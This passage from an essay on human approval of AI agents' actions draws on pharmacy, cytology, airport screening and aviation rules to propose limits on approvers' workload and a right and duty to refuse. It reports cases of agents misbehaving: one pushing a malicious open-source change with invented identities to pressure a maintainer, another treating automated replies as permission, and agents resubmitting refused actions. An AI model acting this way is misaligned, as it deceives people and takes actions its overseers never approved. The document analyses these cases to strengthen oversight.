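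In its guidance *Medication Dispensing*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, rejects any blanket practice of releasing selected medicines without a pharmacist's review. It allows exceptions when waiting could harm the patient, or when a practitioner controls the ordering, preparation and administration of the drug, as in an emergency department. Hospitals must check that staff use the urgent exception only in urgent cases, not for convenience.

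Even so, automatic release is spreading. *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites figures from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists showing that 51.6% of hospitals used it in 2016 and 73.4% in 2023. The figures don't show how many orders are released this way, and much of the use may fall under the exceptions. The catch-22 is that regulators and accreditors won't accept wider use without more evidence, which hospitals can't gather without wider use.

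Mayo Clinic's silent trial partly solves this problem, and any company that requires approval for agents' actions could copy it. Before the company stops sending a type of action to approvers, it can run the new rule in the background for a month and examine every action that an approver refused but the rule would have released. However, this method assumes that the approvers' decisions are correct. If they catch only one harmful action in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company will miss most of the rule's mistakes because the approvers made them too.

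### The case for dropping routine approvals

The best argument for replacing people with an automated reviewer is that many people already skip approval. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. For these users, an automated reviewer checks actions that nobody was checking.

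The paid testers who answered prompts caught far fewer dangerous commands than the program did. The program also did better than people in the flagged sessions from real work, at every level of severity that Anthropic examined. A program also doesn't become less accurate after hundreds of requests, as a bored person might.

Developers can also improve a program that reviews agents' actions, probably by more than a training course could improve a thousand distracted users. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions to see which ones the reviewer missed. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context about the systems it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets,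 its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

It seems right not to send routine actions to a human approver. A company that requires approval for every file edit because it sounds safer is probably making its agents more dangerous, since approvers worn down by routine requests review the important ones less carefully.

But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the formula from earlier helps show when this is worthwhile. Suppose an automated reviewer stops 89% of the shop's harmful deletions before the administrator sees them. The chance that a deletion reaching her is harmful falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. If a mistake costs $100,000 and she catches half of the harmful deletions that still reach her, each review now saves about $5.50 on average, which is less than the $10 her ten minutes cost. If a mistake costs $1 million,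 each review saves about $55 and is still worthwhile.

As automated reviewers improve, human approval therefore stops being worth a person's time, first for actions where a mistake would be cheap and then for those where it would be moderately expensive. The actions that remain, where a mistake would be very expensive, are usually few enough for someone to examine each one properly. The calculation also assumes that the administrator catches half of what the program missed. The testers caught about 5%, and at that rate even the million-dollar review saves only $5.50, so a human approver has to contribute something that the program lacks.

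### What a person adds

A user knows what he wants, while an automated reviewer has to infer it from what he typed. This may partly explain why Claude Code users reject so many more plans than commands. A referral should therefore ask the user about what he wants, since he can answer that. The shop's employee can say whether he wants the dummy accounts deleted or only left out of the report, even though he can't say whether a deletion command is safe.

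Designated approvers often know about the wider situation. The administrator may have heard that the shop's lawyers want one customer's records kept, or that a colleague is halfway through moving the database. Companies can write such facts down for a program to use, and Anthropic's main change after Apollo's attacks was to give its reviewer more context. So approvers' advantage over programs will probably shrink. It will last longest for facts that nobody thought to record, and for cases that call for phoning someone to ask.

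A person can also have the authority to accept a risk. A program might estimate that a new version of the website has a 2% chance of breaking the checkout on the busiest Saturday of the year. Taking that chance is a business decision, to be made by someone the shop has authorized. The pharmacist at the Shanghai hospital does something similar at level 6. The software has already found the risk, and the pharmacist decides whether the doctor's reason justifies taking it. This role doesn't require people to be better than software at spotting danger, so improvements in AI weaken this argument for human approval less than the others.

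People can exercise this authority in advance. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the employee records that the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these bounds. The director makes one decision, with time to think, instead of a long series of approvals during the run. A mistake within the bounds still goes through, so they have to be tight enough that the company could tolerate one.

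The hope that people make different mistakes from the program has the least evidence behind it, since the testers caught so few of the program's misses. An approver who queries the database herself might do much better. Nobody has measured this for agents' actions. There is still some reason to want a person to review the most serious cases. A program used by thousands of companies tends to repeat the same mistake wherever the same situation arises, so one mistake could do damage in many places before anyone notices. Approvers' mistakes are probably more scattered.

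Claude Code also returns to manual approval when the automated reviewer blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. This is a sensible rule because repeated blocks suggest that either the agent is attempting something it shouldn't or the reviewer has misunderstood the task, and the user can often tell which. But the user needs to see what the reviewer blocked and why, since the next command alone would give him less information than the reviewer had.

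### Moving the gate

The deployer sets the rules for which actions need approval, but approvers are usually the first to notice when those rules are wrong. An approver should tell the deployer if she has answered 200 identical requests without needing to look anything up. She should tell the deployer more urgently if she finds in a log that the agent deleted customer records without asking anyone.

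The deployer then needs a way to act on such reports. At the Shanghai hospital, doctors can send in evidence for a treatment that the rules don't cover, and pharmacists decide whether to add it. The share of prescriptions at level 6 fell quickly after the hospital introduced the system and levelled off at around 3.7% in mid-2023. Doctors may have learned to prescribe within the limits, or pharmacists may have removed needless warnings by changing the rules.

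An unbroken run of approvals isn't enough reason to stop requiring approval, because an approver who has stopped reading the requests would also approve them all. Before the shop drops a type of request from the administrator's queue, someone else should carefully check a sample of the ones she approved.

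## How much one approver may take on

A company can require approval at the right points and still send one person more requests than she can examine. Other professions have had this problem for decades, and in a few of them the law limits how much checking one person may do.

People who check more things make more mistakes because they have more chances to, and they may also get worse at each check. A limit on each person's workload only helps with the second effect. If a company moves 100 requests from one approver to an equally alert colleague, the total number of expected mistakes stays the same.

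### Errors by hospital pharmacists

*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, a study at a large hospital in Houston, Texas, shows how hard it is to tell the two effects apart. In the year it covers, from July 2011, 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 medication orders, and the hospital's reporting system recorded 92 verification errors. Of the 50 pharmacists, 31 made at least one error, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015).

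Pharmacy Times reports 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders in a shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. Errors per shift more than quadrupled from the lowest workload to the highest, but this may not all be due to fatigue, because a pharmacist who verifies 450 orders has three times as many chances to make a mistake as one who verifies 150.

Correcting the error rates by dividing by the number of orders gives figures that can't be right. At 150 orders a shift, 2.58 errors per 100 shifts is about 17 errors per 100,000 orders. The same calculation gives about 28 for the middle group and up to 28 for the top group. But the overall rate was 4.87 per 100,000 orders (92 divided by 1,887,751), and an average can't be lower than all of its parts.

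The likeliest explanation is that a "shift" here means the whole pharmacy's shift, with several pharmacists on duty. A year has about 1,100 day, evening and night shifts, and 92 errors over 1,100 shifts is 8.4 per 100, which is in line with the published rates. Each of those shifts would have handled about 1,700 orders. If a typical pharmacist verified 300 of them, about six pharmacists were working. That gives a rough estimate of the error rate per order:

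| Orders per pharmacist per shift | Errors per 100 shifts | Errors per 100,000 orders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 (taken as 150) | 2.58 | 2.9 |
| 201 to 400 (taken as 300) | 8.44 | 4.7 |
| Over 400 (taken as 450) | 11.11 | 4.1 |

On this estimate, the error rate per order rises by about 60% from the lightest shifts to the middle ones and then stops rising. Most of the increase in errors per shift comes from the larger number of orders. The estimate assumes six pharmacists on every shift, which is surely wrong. If busy shifts had more pharmacists, they handled more orders than estimated, and the error rate per order rose less. The study is therefore good evidence that heavy shifts produce more errors, but weak evidence that they make pharmacists worse at checking.

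The hospital also relied on staff to report errors voluntarily. Pharmacy Times's rates by severity work out to 71 errors that reached a patient without serious harm, 2 that caused harm and only 19 near misses. One would expect more near misses, so staff probably left many unreported. Galt, Fuji and colleagues (2019) found in *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety* that only 51% of inpatient pharmacists surveyed in Nebraska in 2008 reported errors to outside voluntary programmes. If busy staff report less, the Houston figures understate the effect of a heavy workload. Nobody counted the faulty orders either, so the share the pharmacists caught is unknown.

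*Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services* (Shao, Chan and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of exposure by measuring pharmacists' queries per 10,000 prescriptions. It followed two large medical centres in Taiwan from 2012 to 2018. The pharmacists handled an average of 52 prescriptions per working day and raised about 30 queries per 10,000. Each additional prescription per pharmacist per day was associated with about 2% fewer queries. Queries about problems that the software had already flagged, such as drug allergies, also fell, so the warnings didn't make up for the lack of time.

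This is better evidence that people check less carefully when they have more to do, but it isn't conclusive because the hospitals were also improving their software over those years. Dispensing errors fell as workload increased in the earlier years, but rose slightly with workload in the later years.

Shao and colleagues also report that Japanese law limits pharmacists to 40 prescriptions a day, while Taiwan's hospital accreditation rules set the limit at 40 for inpatients or 70 for outpatients. Houston's pharmacists often verified several hundred orders, but Taiwanese pharmacists also do all the dispensing themselves, so each prescription takes them much more work. Daily limits don't carry over from one country's pharmacists to another's, so they won't carry over to approvers of AI agents either, and approvers need a method for setting their own.

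### How fast and for how long

The best-known figures on code review come from a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems, published in 2006 by SmartBear, which sells review software. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines of code at a time, at no more than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The study measured the faults reviewers found per line, so a low figure could mean that they missed faults or that the code had few. The recommendations also predate AI-written code. An agent can produce a 2,000-line change in minutes, and reviewing it at SmartBear's fastest recommended pace would take four hours.

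*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray at airports may review images continuously. They should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then stop reviewing them for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

Little evidence supports the 20-minute limit. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners work through a 60-minute simulation, some with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and some without breaks. They found no decrease in performance in either group, although the screeners who took breaks were less distressed.

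In a field study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues followed 41 screeners at an international airport for four months. The equipment projected pictures of weapons and other threats onto images of real bags and recorded whether the screener noticed them. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes, while the other kept to 20. In the 60-minute group, the share of threats detected held steady over time when images came at a low or average pace. When images came fast, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more threats.

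Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same pattern. When screeners in that study analysed more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. But screeners in the longer group could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average. The result supports longer sessions for people who can end them when they choose, but is weaker evidence for people who have to keep going.

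For approvers, the pace of requests probably matters more than the length of the session, so requiring a break every 20 minutes is the wrong limit if 100 requests can pile up between breaks.

### A hundred slides a day

The most detailed legal limit applies to people who examine cervical smears under a microscope for abnormal cells. Their work resembles an approver's in that most slides are normal and a missed abnormality can be fatal. In the 1980s, some American laboratories paid screeners by the case or gave them quotas of more than 200 slides a day (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). After newspaper reports about these "Pap mills", Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to the limit.

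The present rule, as the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations) sets it out, has several parts:

- Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting all the laboratories they work for.
- The 100 slides must take at least eight hours. Someone who screens for fewer hours gets a proportionate limit, so four hours allows 50 slides.
- A supervisor sets a limit for each screener according to their performance, and reassesses it at least every six months. One part of that assessment is a second look at 10% of the cases the screener called negative.
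- The 100 is an absolute maximum and "must not be employed as an individual's performance target".
- The laboratory records each person's slides and hours.

Screeners share the duty to keep records. A rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* requires them to also document the slides they examined for any other employer.

The rule also weights slides differently. Some preparations that spread the cells over half the slide or less count as half a slide. Paxton describes similar weights for slides on which a machine picks out the areas a person should look at. Such a slide counts as 0.5 if the screener finds nothing abnormal in those areas, and as 1.5 if she has to go on to examine the whole slide.

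The rule has a weak scientific basis. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that officials chose the original numbers "without any scientific backing". The federal inspection guidance, *Interpretive Guidelines §493.1274(d)(2)* (2015), acknowledges that not everyone can accurately examine 100 slides in a day. Paxton reports a stricter limit of 80 in California, and proposed revisions to New York's standards, in the Wadsworth Center's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), include a limit of 80 gynaecological slides within the total of 100.

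Moriarty still considers workload limits one of the main reasons screening quality has improved since 1988. Even a somewhat arbitrary limit can be useful if screeners would otherwise read 200 slides a day.

### A duty to stop

Someone can be within a daily limit and still be unfit to work. US rules for airline pilots therefore combine limits on working hours with duties for both pilot and airline. The regulation *Fitness for duty* requires pilots to report rested and to state before each flight that they are fit. If a pilot reports for duty too tired to work safely, the airline may not assign the work and the pilot may not accept it.

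The FAA's *Request for Legal Interpretation of § 117.5(d) Fitness for Duty Affirmation*, a letter from the US aviation regulator, calls fitness for duty a joint responsibility. The airline must give pilots a meaningful opportunity to rest and take them off duty immediately if they say they are too tired. FAA guidance adds that the airline must then replace them with someone who is fit.

The rules don't define how much fatigue is too much, because it depends on the person and the task. The letter discusses a pilot who wakes at 8 a.m. and feels alert at 5:30 p.m., before an overnight flight from Chicago to London. She knows she will be dangerously tired by 1 a.m. unless she sleeps for two hours in the plane's rest area. The FAA lets her declare herself fit if she can reasonably expect to get that sleep. She can't reasonably expect it if she has repeatedly been unable to rest on that route.

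An approver could apply the same test at the start of a day. She may feel fine at nine o'clock, with a long queue and two breaks scheduled. If she has missed those breaks every day this week because of urgent requests, she shouldn't accept the queue on the assumption that she will get them today.

Nuclear plants have a procedure for people who become too tired during a shift. Under the eCFR's *Self-declarations*, if someone working under a waiver of the hour limits declares that they are too tired to do the job safely, the plant must immediately stop them, though the rule has an exception. According to FindLaw's *Self-declarations*, the plant can then move the person to other duties only if an assessment shows that they are fit for them, and the person must have a break of at least 10 hours before returning to the original ones. Another rule, on CustomsMobile, requires a written procedure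 that describes the rights and responsibilities of both the worker and the plant.

Employers in both industries can get exceptions to the hour limits. An airline may exceed them only with the FAA's approval and under a system that is at least as safe as the limits (the eCFR's *Fatigue risk management system* lists what the system must contain). The US nuclear regulator has proposed adding an exception for "sequestration events" and ending the annual fatigue reports that plants send it (NRC, 2026). Ending the reports would reduce paperwork but make it harder to notice a plant where exceptions have become routine.

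A code for approvers should similarly place duties on both the approver and the deployer. The approver shouldn't start work when she is unfit, and should stop and say so if she becomes unfit. The deployer should then relieve her at once and either find a replacement or keep the requests waiting. It shouldn't penalize her for stopping, because an approver who would lose part of her bonus will probably decide that she is fit to continue.

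Tired people can misjudge how tired they are. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training overseers to notice when their attention is flagging. They also suggest that when an overseer misses a planted error, the company could respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. Planted errors would identify some tired people who believe they are still alert.

### Setting the limit in minutes

Approvers' requests vary far more than slides do, so their limit should be in minutes of checking rather than numbers of requests. If a certain kind of request needs *t* minutes and *n* of them arrive in a day, they use up *n* × *t* minutes. The total for all kinds must not exceed *M*, the minutes that the approver has for checking:

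*n*₁*t*₁ + *n*₂*t*₂ + *n*₃*t*₃ + … ≤ *M*

The right *t* is hard to find. A company can't just time its approvers at work, because they may already be rushing. The American pharmacists in Dakwa and colleagues' study spent about 8 seconds on a simple order. At that pace, an approver could make 3,600 checks in an eight-hour day, but that doesn't make 3,600 a safe workload.

Moriarty suggests a better approach for slides, in which one decides what share of abnormalities screeners should detect and then finds the workload at which they detect that share. If the goal is 95% and screeners meet it at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. For approvers, a company could prepare sample requests, some with known faults, and give people different amounts of time to check them. The right *t* is roughly the point at which people stop finding more faults when given more time.

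*M* is much less than a full working day, since it leaves out breaks, other work and some time in reserve. Suppose the online shop's database administrator works eight hours. She spends two of them on her own database work, which also keeps her in practice. In each of the other six, she reviews requests for 40 minutes and does something else for 20, which gives her 240 minutes for reviewing. The shop keeps 20% of that in reserve for faulty requests, which take longer than sound ones because she has to work out what is wrong and explain it. So *M* is 192 minutes.

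The 40-minute session is at the upper end of what Buser and colleagues suggest for baggage screeners, so it is only a starting point for approvers. The times in this example are invented, except for the ten minutes the six questions took in the earlier calculation.

| Kind of request | Minutes each | Requests per day | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to one customer's record, easy to restore | 3 | 20 | 60 |
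| Change to many records, with an undo that works | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Permanent deletion or change to payment data | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| **All requests** | | **32** | **210** |

The queue is 18 minutes too long. The shop could have an automated reviewer or a trainee decide six of the simplest requests, which would leave the administrator with 26. If the shop also wants a second approver for permanent deletions, that person needs 60 minutes too.

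A cap of 26 requests a day wouldn't protect her. If all 26 were permanent deletions, she would need 520 minutes to review them, which is longer than her working day. A single 2,000-line code change would use up all 240 of her reviewing minutes, including the reserve, even at SmartBear's fastest pace.

The limit should apply to each session as well as to the day. In 40 minutes, the approver can check four changes that each affect many records, or two permanent deletions. If she regularly gets through twice as many, either the shop has overestimated the time they need or she isn't checking them properly. Someone can recheck a few of her approvals to find out which. The shop should also review her personal limit every six months, as laboratories do, and lower it sooner if she starts to miss faults.

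The limit should cover every approval a person gives, including those for other employers and for her own agents. An approver who has spent the morning answering prompts from her own coding agent isn't fresh when her employer's approval queue opens at noon.

Agents can also work through the night, which people can't do safely for long. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dividing long-running tasks among several people in shifts. If a company instead wakes its only administrator at 3 a.m. to approve a deletion, the administrator will probably answer quickly without checking the request properly. Most deletions can wait until morning. For the few actions that can't, such as disabling a stolen password, the company should have somebody awake and on duty.

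### When a limit becomes a quota

A maximum can easily become an expectation. Despite the rule that 100 slides is not a target, Robert Bredt, an inspector whom Paxton interviewed, estimated that laboratories set 95% to 99% of their screeners at the maximum. Moriarty warned that people can treat the limit as "something to shoot for". When the first machine-assisted system arrived, with a limit of 200 slides, she heard rumours of employers who might tell screeners to finish all 200 before going home, though she didn't know of anyone who did.

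A manager may treat an approver's limit as a target. If the administrator used 150 of her 192 minutes, her manager may ask why she didn't use the rest. The code should therefore say that unused minutes are not a performance problem. The company should start new approvers well below the maximum and raise their limits only if they catch faults reliably. It can also track how many requests were still waiting at the end of the day to judge how well the deployer planned the work, not how hard the approver worked.

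Deployers may also exceed a limit without noticing. Bredt said that he had never seen a laboratory discover for itself that someone had screened too many slides. The laboratory's forms would show whether the total was over 100, but somebody needed a calculator to account for the hours. Approval software can do this calculation itself. When the administrator runs out of minutes, the software should stop sending her requests. The agents should then wait or work on something else.

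Waiting delays work, and a company under pressure will want to make exceptions. Occasional exceptions are reasonable if the deployer records them and the approver is free to refuse. If the queue is too long every day, the deployer has to appoint more approvers, run fewer agents or move the approval gate. Asking the approver to work faster may clear the queue, but in Turan's model of an overloaded reviewer, referring too many actions let more of the dangerous ones through.

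### What rest can't fix

A workload limit would have helped Anthropic's paid testers very little, because they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

Baggage screeners do much better at a very different task. In the earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, even screeners who worked fast detected 94% of the projected threats at the start. Their job is to look for threats, and in the four-month study the equipment also told them whether they had noticed each projected one. Most people who approve agents' actions have neither a clear assignment nor regular feedback, and working shorter hours won't give them either.

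Rest also doesn't solve the problem that harmful requests are rare. Buser and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, which is one reason airports show screeners fake ones. As automated reviewers improve, fewer harmful requests will reach approvers, who may then miss a larger share of them even with plenty of time.

To test whether an approver misses bad requests because she has too many to review, a company could halve her queue for a month, keep planting the same kinds of test requests, and see whether she catches more of them. If she does, the old limit was too high. If she still misses most of them, the company should give her better information or training, or stop relying on her approval for that kind of action.

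## The right and the duty to refuse

An approver with enough time, training and information may still approve a bad action because saying no would get her into trouble. She needs a *right to refuse*, so that nobody may punish her for saying no in good faith. That right alone would still let her approve a deletion she doesn't understand, so the people whom the action would harm also need her to have a *duty to refuse* whenever her checks have failed or she couldn't do them. If she had this duty without the right, she might have to choose between violating the duty and risking her job.

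### The pharmacist's corresponding responsibility

American pharmacists have had a duty of this kind for decades when they fill prescriptions for controlled drugs such as opioids. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription*, such a prescription is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. The prescriber is responsible for this, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription". Both a pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription and the person who issued it face penalties.

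The pharmacist's responsibility doesn't reduce the prescriber's. In the shop, the employee would likewise remain responsible for what he asks the agent to do, and the administrator for allowing it.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the rule, applies "knowingly" to any prescription that the pharmacist "knows or has reason to know" is invalid, as FDA Law Blog's *Identifying and Resolving Red Flags* (2022) explains. So a pharmacist can't protect herself by not looking. The reason to know is usually a *red flag*, a circumstance that should make her pause. Before filling the prescription, she has to resolve the concern and record how she did it. *Prescribing Red Flags* (Houck, 2025) lists some ways to resolve it, such as checking the patient's diagnosis, calling the prescriber, or looking in a state database of the patient's other prescriptions.

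In a DEA decision in the Federal Register (2025), an expert reviewed prescriptions that a Texas pharmacy had filled. Some had red flags that no pharmacist could have resolved, and others had red flags that a pharmacist might have resolved but that the pharmacy's documents showed no effort to resolve. The expert concluded that filling either kind fell below the standard of care. Some patients in the second group may have needed the drug, but the pharmacy dispensed it without finding out. By the same standard, the shop's administrator has reason to know about the 212 customers if she could have counted them in a few seconds, whether or not she ran the query.

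Houck takes eight red flags from the government's case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens. U.S. Pharmacist's *Addressing Red Flags With Controlled-Substance Prescriptions* adds another, a justified refusal by a different pharmacy. Several have plausible counterparts in an approval queue:

| Warning sign in a pharmacy | Possible counterpart for an approver |
|---|---|
| A prescriber orders the same drug, directions and quantity for many people | An agent gives the same stock reason for many different actions |
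| The patient repeatedly wants refills early | The agent keeps asking for more money or access than the task should need |
| The prescriptions combine an opioid, a benzodiazepine and a muscle relaxant | The agent wants permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading customer records and e-mailing outsiders |
| The patient fills prescriptions at several pharmacies at once | The same request goes to several approvers |
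| The patient pays cash but uses insurance for other drugs | The agent avoids the usual tool, which would have kept a log |
| Another pharmacy has refused | Another approver or an automated reviewer has refused |

All of these can have innocent explanations. For example, an agent may give the same reason forty times because it is doing the same job each time.

Brushwood, in *DEA imposes new responsibility to document resolution of “red flags”*, objects that the DEA has never used the term "red flag" in a regulation or explained how it expects pharmacists to recognise or resolve one. Pharmacists have had to work this out from enforcement actions against their colleagues. A company should therefore give approvers a list of warning signs and explain what would resolve each one before it blames anyone for missing them.

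### Pressure to fill prescriptions quickly

In January 2025, the Justice Department sued Walgreens, which had more than 8,000 pharmacies. It alleged that the company's pharmacists had knowingly filled millions of unlawful prescriptions since about August 2012, despite clear red flags. It also alleged that Walgreens had systematically pressured them to work too quickly to confirm that prescriptions were valid. According to Healthcare Dive, Walgreens defended itself and sued the same day, asking a court to clarify what the law requires of pharmacists.

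The two sides settled in April. According to the Justice Department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350M*, the company agreed to pay $300 million, an amount based on its ability to pay, and another $50 million if it is sold or merges before fiscal year 2032. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

If they were, speed was only part of the problem. The government also accused Walgreens of refusing to share its data on prescribers with its pharmacists, and of preventing pharmacists from warning one another about certain prescribers. A pharmacist in that position could take her duty seriously and still lack the time and the information to perform it.

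The settlement therefore gives the company duties of its own. For seven years, Walgreens has to train its staff annually, verify that its pharmacies have enough people to meet their legal obligations, and block prescriptions from prescribers it knows are writing illegitimate ones. An individual pharmacist could not arrange the staffing or the blocking. Similarly, a deployer that imposes a duty to refuse should have to provide enough approvers and tell them what it knows about any agent that has caused trouble before.

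### How much doubt is enough

An approver is rarely certain that an action is harmful, so a code needs some way to set the amount of doubt that obliges her to refuse. Let *q* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if she approves a harmful action, and *D* the cost of the delay if she refuses a harmless one. Approving costs *q* × *L* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *q*) × *D*. Refusing is cheaper when

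*q* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

Suppose a harmful deletion costs the shop $100,000 and a needless refusal costs $200. The administrator should refuse if the chance of harm is above 0.2%. If one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, the chance for an ordinary request is 0.1%, but a single warning sign that she can't explain could easily raise it above 0.2%.

The threshold can also be very high. If an agent asks to disable a password that appears to be stolen, approving by mistake might lock one employee out for a morning, at a cost of $500, while refusing by mistake might let a thief do $50,000 of damage. The approver should then say yes unless she is more than 99% sure that the request is wrong.

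An approver who reviews forty actions a day won't do this calculation for each one, but her company can use it to write a rule. If an action could do serious harm and is hard to undo, she must refuse when any warning sign remains unresolved or when she couldn't complete the required checks. If little is at stake, she may refuse but doesn't have to, and a vague unease is enough reason to ask a question.

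### Short of a flat no

Refusing an action doesn't have to end the task. Gaube and colleagues list several ways an overseer can intervene in an AI system's work, including correcting an output, flagging a case and escalating a decision. An approver has similar choices.

She can ask for evidence from the database, such as a list of which of the 252 accounts have ever made a payment.

She can narrow the action, for example by letting the agent deactivate the 40 accounts on the developers' list but not delete anything that matches a pattern.

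She can also have the agent run the command on a copy first. The administrator would copy the database, run the deletion there, rebuild the sales report and compare it with a report from the original data. If the deletion has removed real customers' orders, the rebuilt report will show lower revenue for past months, and she'll see the problem even if she never thought to count payments. But the copy must not be able to contact outside systems. If the shop's software sends a farewell e-mail whenever it deletes an account, the trial run would send 212 of them to real customers. A trial run also won't reveal that a developer is using one of the dummies to monitor the live checkout.

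If a decision is beyond the approver's knowledge or authority, she should escalate it to someone who can judge the point in dispute, who may not be her manager. Texas applies this principle when a nurse challenges whether a physician's order is medically reasonable. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025), the medical staff or medical director decides that question. The approver should pass on what she has already found and keep the action blocked until somebody answers, because if it went ahead without an answer, escalating would only have delayed its approval.

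### A maintainer under pressure

Refusing is harder when somebody argues back. In July 2026, AISI was testing AI models on a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

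In the most serious case, an agent submitted a harmful change to an open-source project. It then used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The warning had come from someone outside the project. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to work on after more than 20 internship rejections. When he posted that the change was malicious, the agent, posing as two other users, explained in detail why he was wrong. Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

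An approver in this position shouldn't count the people on each side, because two confident accounts may belong to one agent. Demir's second opinion was useful, but it came from a model made by the same company as the one he was arguing with. A safe test of what the code does would have been more independent. The submitter had to show that the change was safe, and many reassurances didn't do that. The maintainer didn't have to prove that anyone was malicious.

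This is one incident under unusual test conditions, so it doesn't show how often people resist such pressure. Demir was there only because he needed something for his résumé, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What silence means

The agent in that incident required an explicit yes, but others may accept less. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as authorisation. The software that controls the gate, not the agent, should therefore decide what counts as approval. It should accept only an explicit yes to the particular action from a named approver, not an out-of-office reply or a thumbs-up in a group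 chat where people are discussing other things.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action doesn't run. If actions went ahead unless somebody objected within an hour, approvals would be easiest to get when approvers were overloaded or asleep, and anyone who wanted a bad action approved would have a reason to submit it then.

For the few actions where waiting is dangerous, the company can decide in advance what should happen. It might let an agent lock an account for up to two hours if nobody responds within five minutes to a report of a stolen password. An authorised person has already approved that limited response, so silence isn't being treated as approval. The response should be easy for staff to reverse, such as a lock rather than a deletion.

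Silence shouldn't count as a considered refusal either. If it did, an approver could avoid difficult decisions by letting requests expire, and the employee would never learn whether the approver had found a problem or just hadn't reviewed the request. The software should show the employee that nobody has decided.

### Asking until someone agrees

When two approvers both have to say yes, a second reviewer makes a harmful action less likely to run. When an agent can take a refused action to another approver, one yes is enough, and each additional approver makes the harmful action more likely to run. If each approver wrongly approves it with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one yes in *n* attempts is

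1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Even if approvers are careful and miss only 10% of harmful actions, an agent that keeps asking has a 41% chance of getting a harmful action approved within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten. If they miss half, the chance is 75% within two attempts. Approvers tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures, but an agent that rewords its request after every refusal may raise them again.

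Pharmacists have the same problem when a patient takes a refused prescription to another pharmacy. The warning signs listed in *U.S. Pharmacist* help only if the next pharmacist learns about the earlier refusal. In *Recent ruling on “red flags” creates a novel situation for pharmacists*, Brushwood reports that a federal judge in Ohio has required pharmacists to document refusals of opioid prescriptions.

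When an approver refuses an agent's action, the software should apply the refusal to any action with the same effect. If the administrator refuses to delete the 252 accounts, the refusal should also cover a script that does the same thing, or 26 smaller deletions of up to ten accounts each. The software should send any new attempt back to her, or to someone more senior who can see her reasons, and require the agent to state what has changed. Limiting the deletion to the 40 accounts on the developers' list would justify a new decision, but saying that the deletion is urgent would not. Software will sometimes fail to recognise that two commands have the same effect, so approvers also need to be able to search earlier refusals.

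If the agent keeps trying, somebody should pause it and find out why. Giving in could also affect its later behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a developer treats approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, so the system learns to produce whatever gets approved. An agent whose request was approved on the fifth attempt might then learn to make five attempts.

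### Protecting the person who refuses

The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) describes a procedure for Texas nurses whose supervisors ask them to do something that they believe would violate their duty to a patient, such as accepting an unsafe assignment. The nurse must invoke safe harbor in writing before she starts the work. If a patient needs her immediately, she can instead tell her supervisor, who must write it down, and then write a detailed account herself before she goes home. A peer review committee decides whether the assignment would violate her duty. The employer may not punish her for asking in good faith, which under the Texas Occupations Code means that she had a reasonable factual or legal basis. She can't waive this right in a contract.

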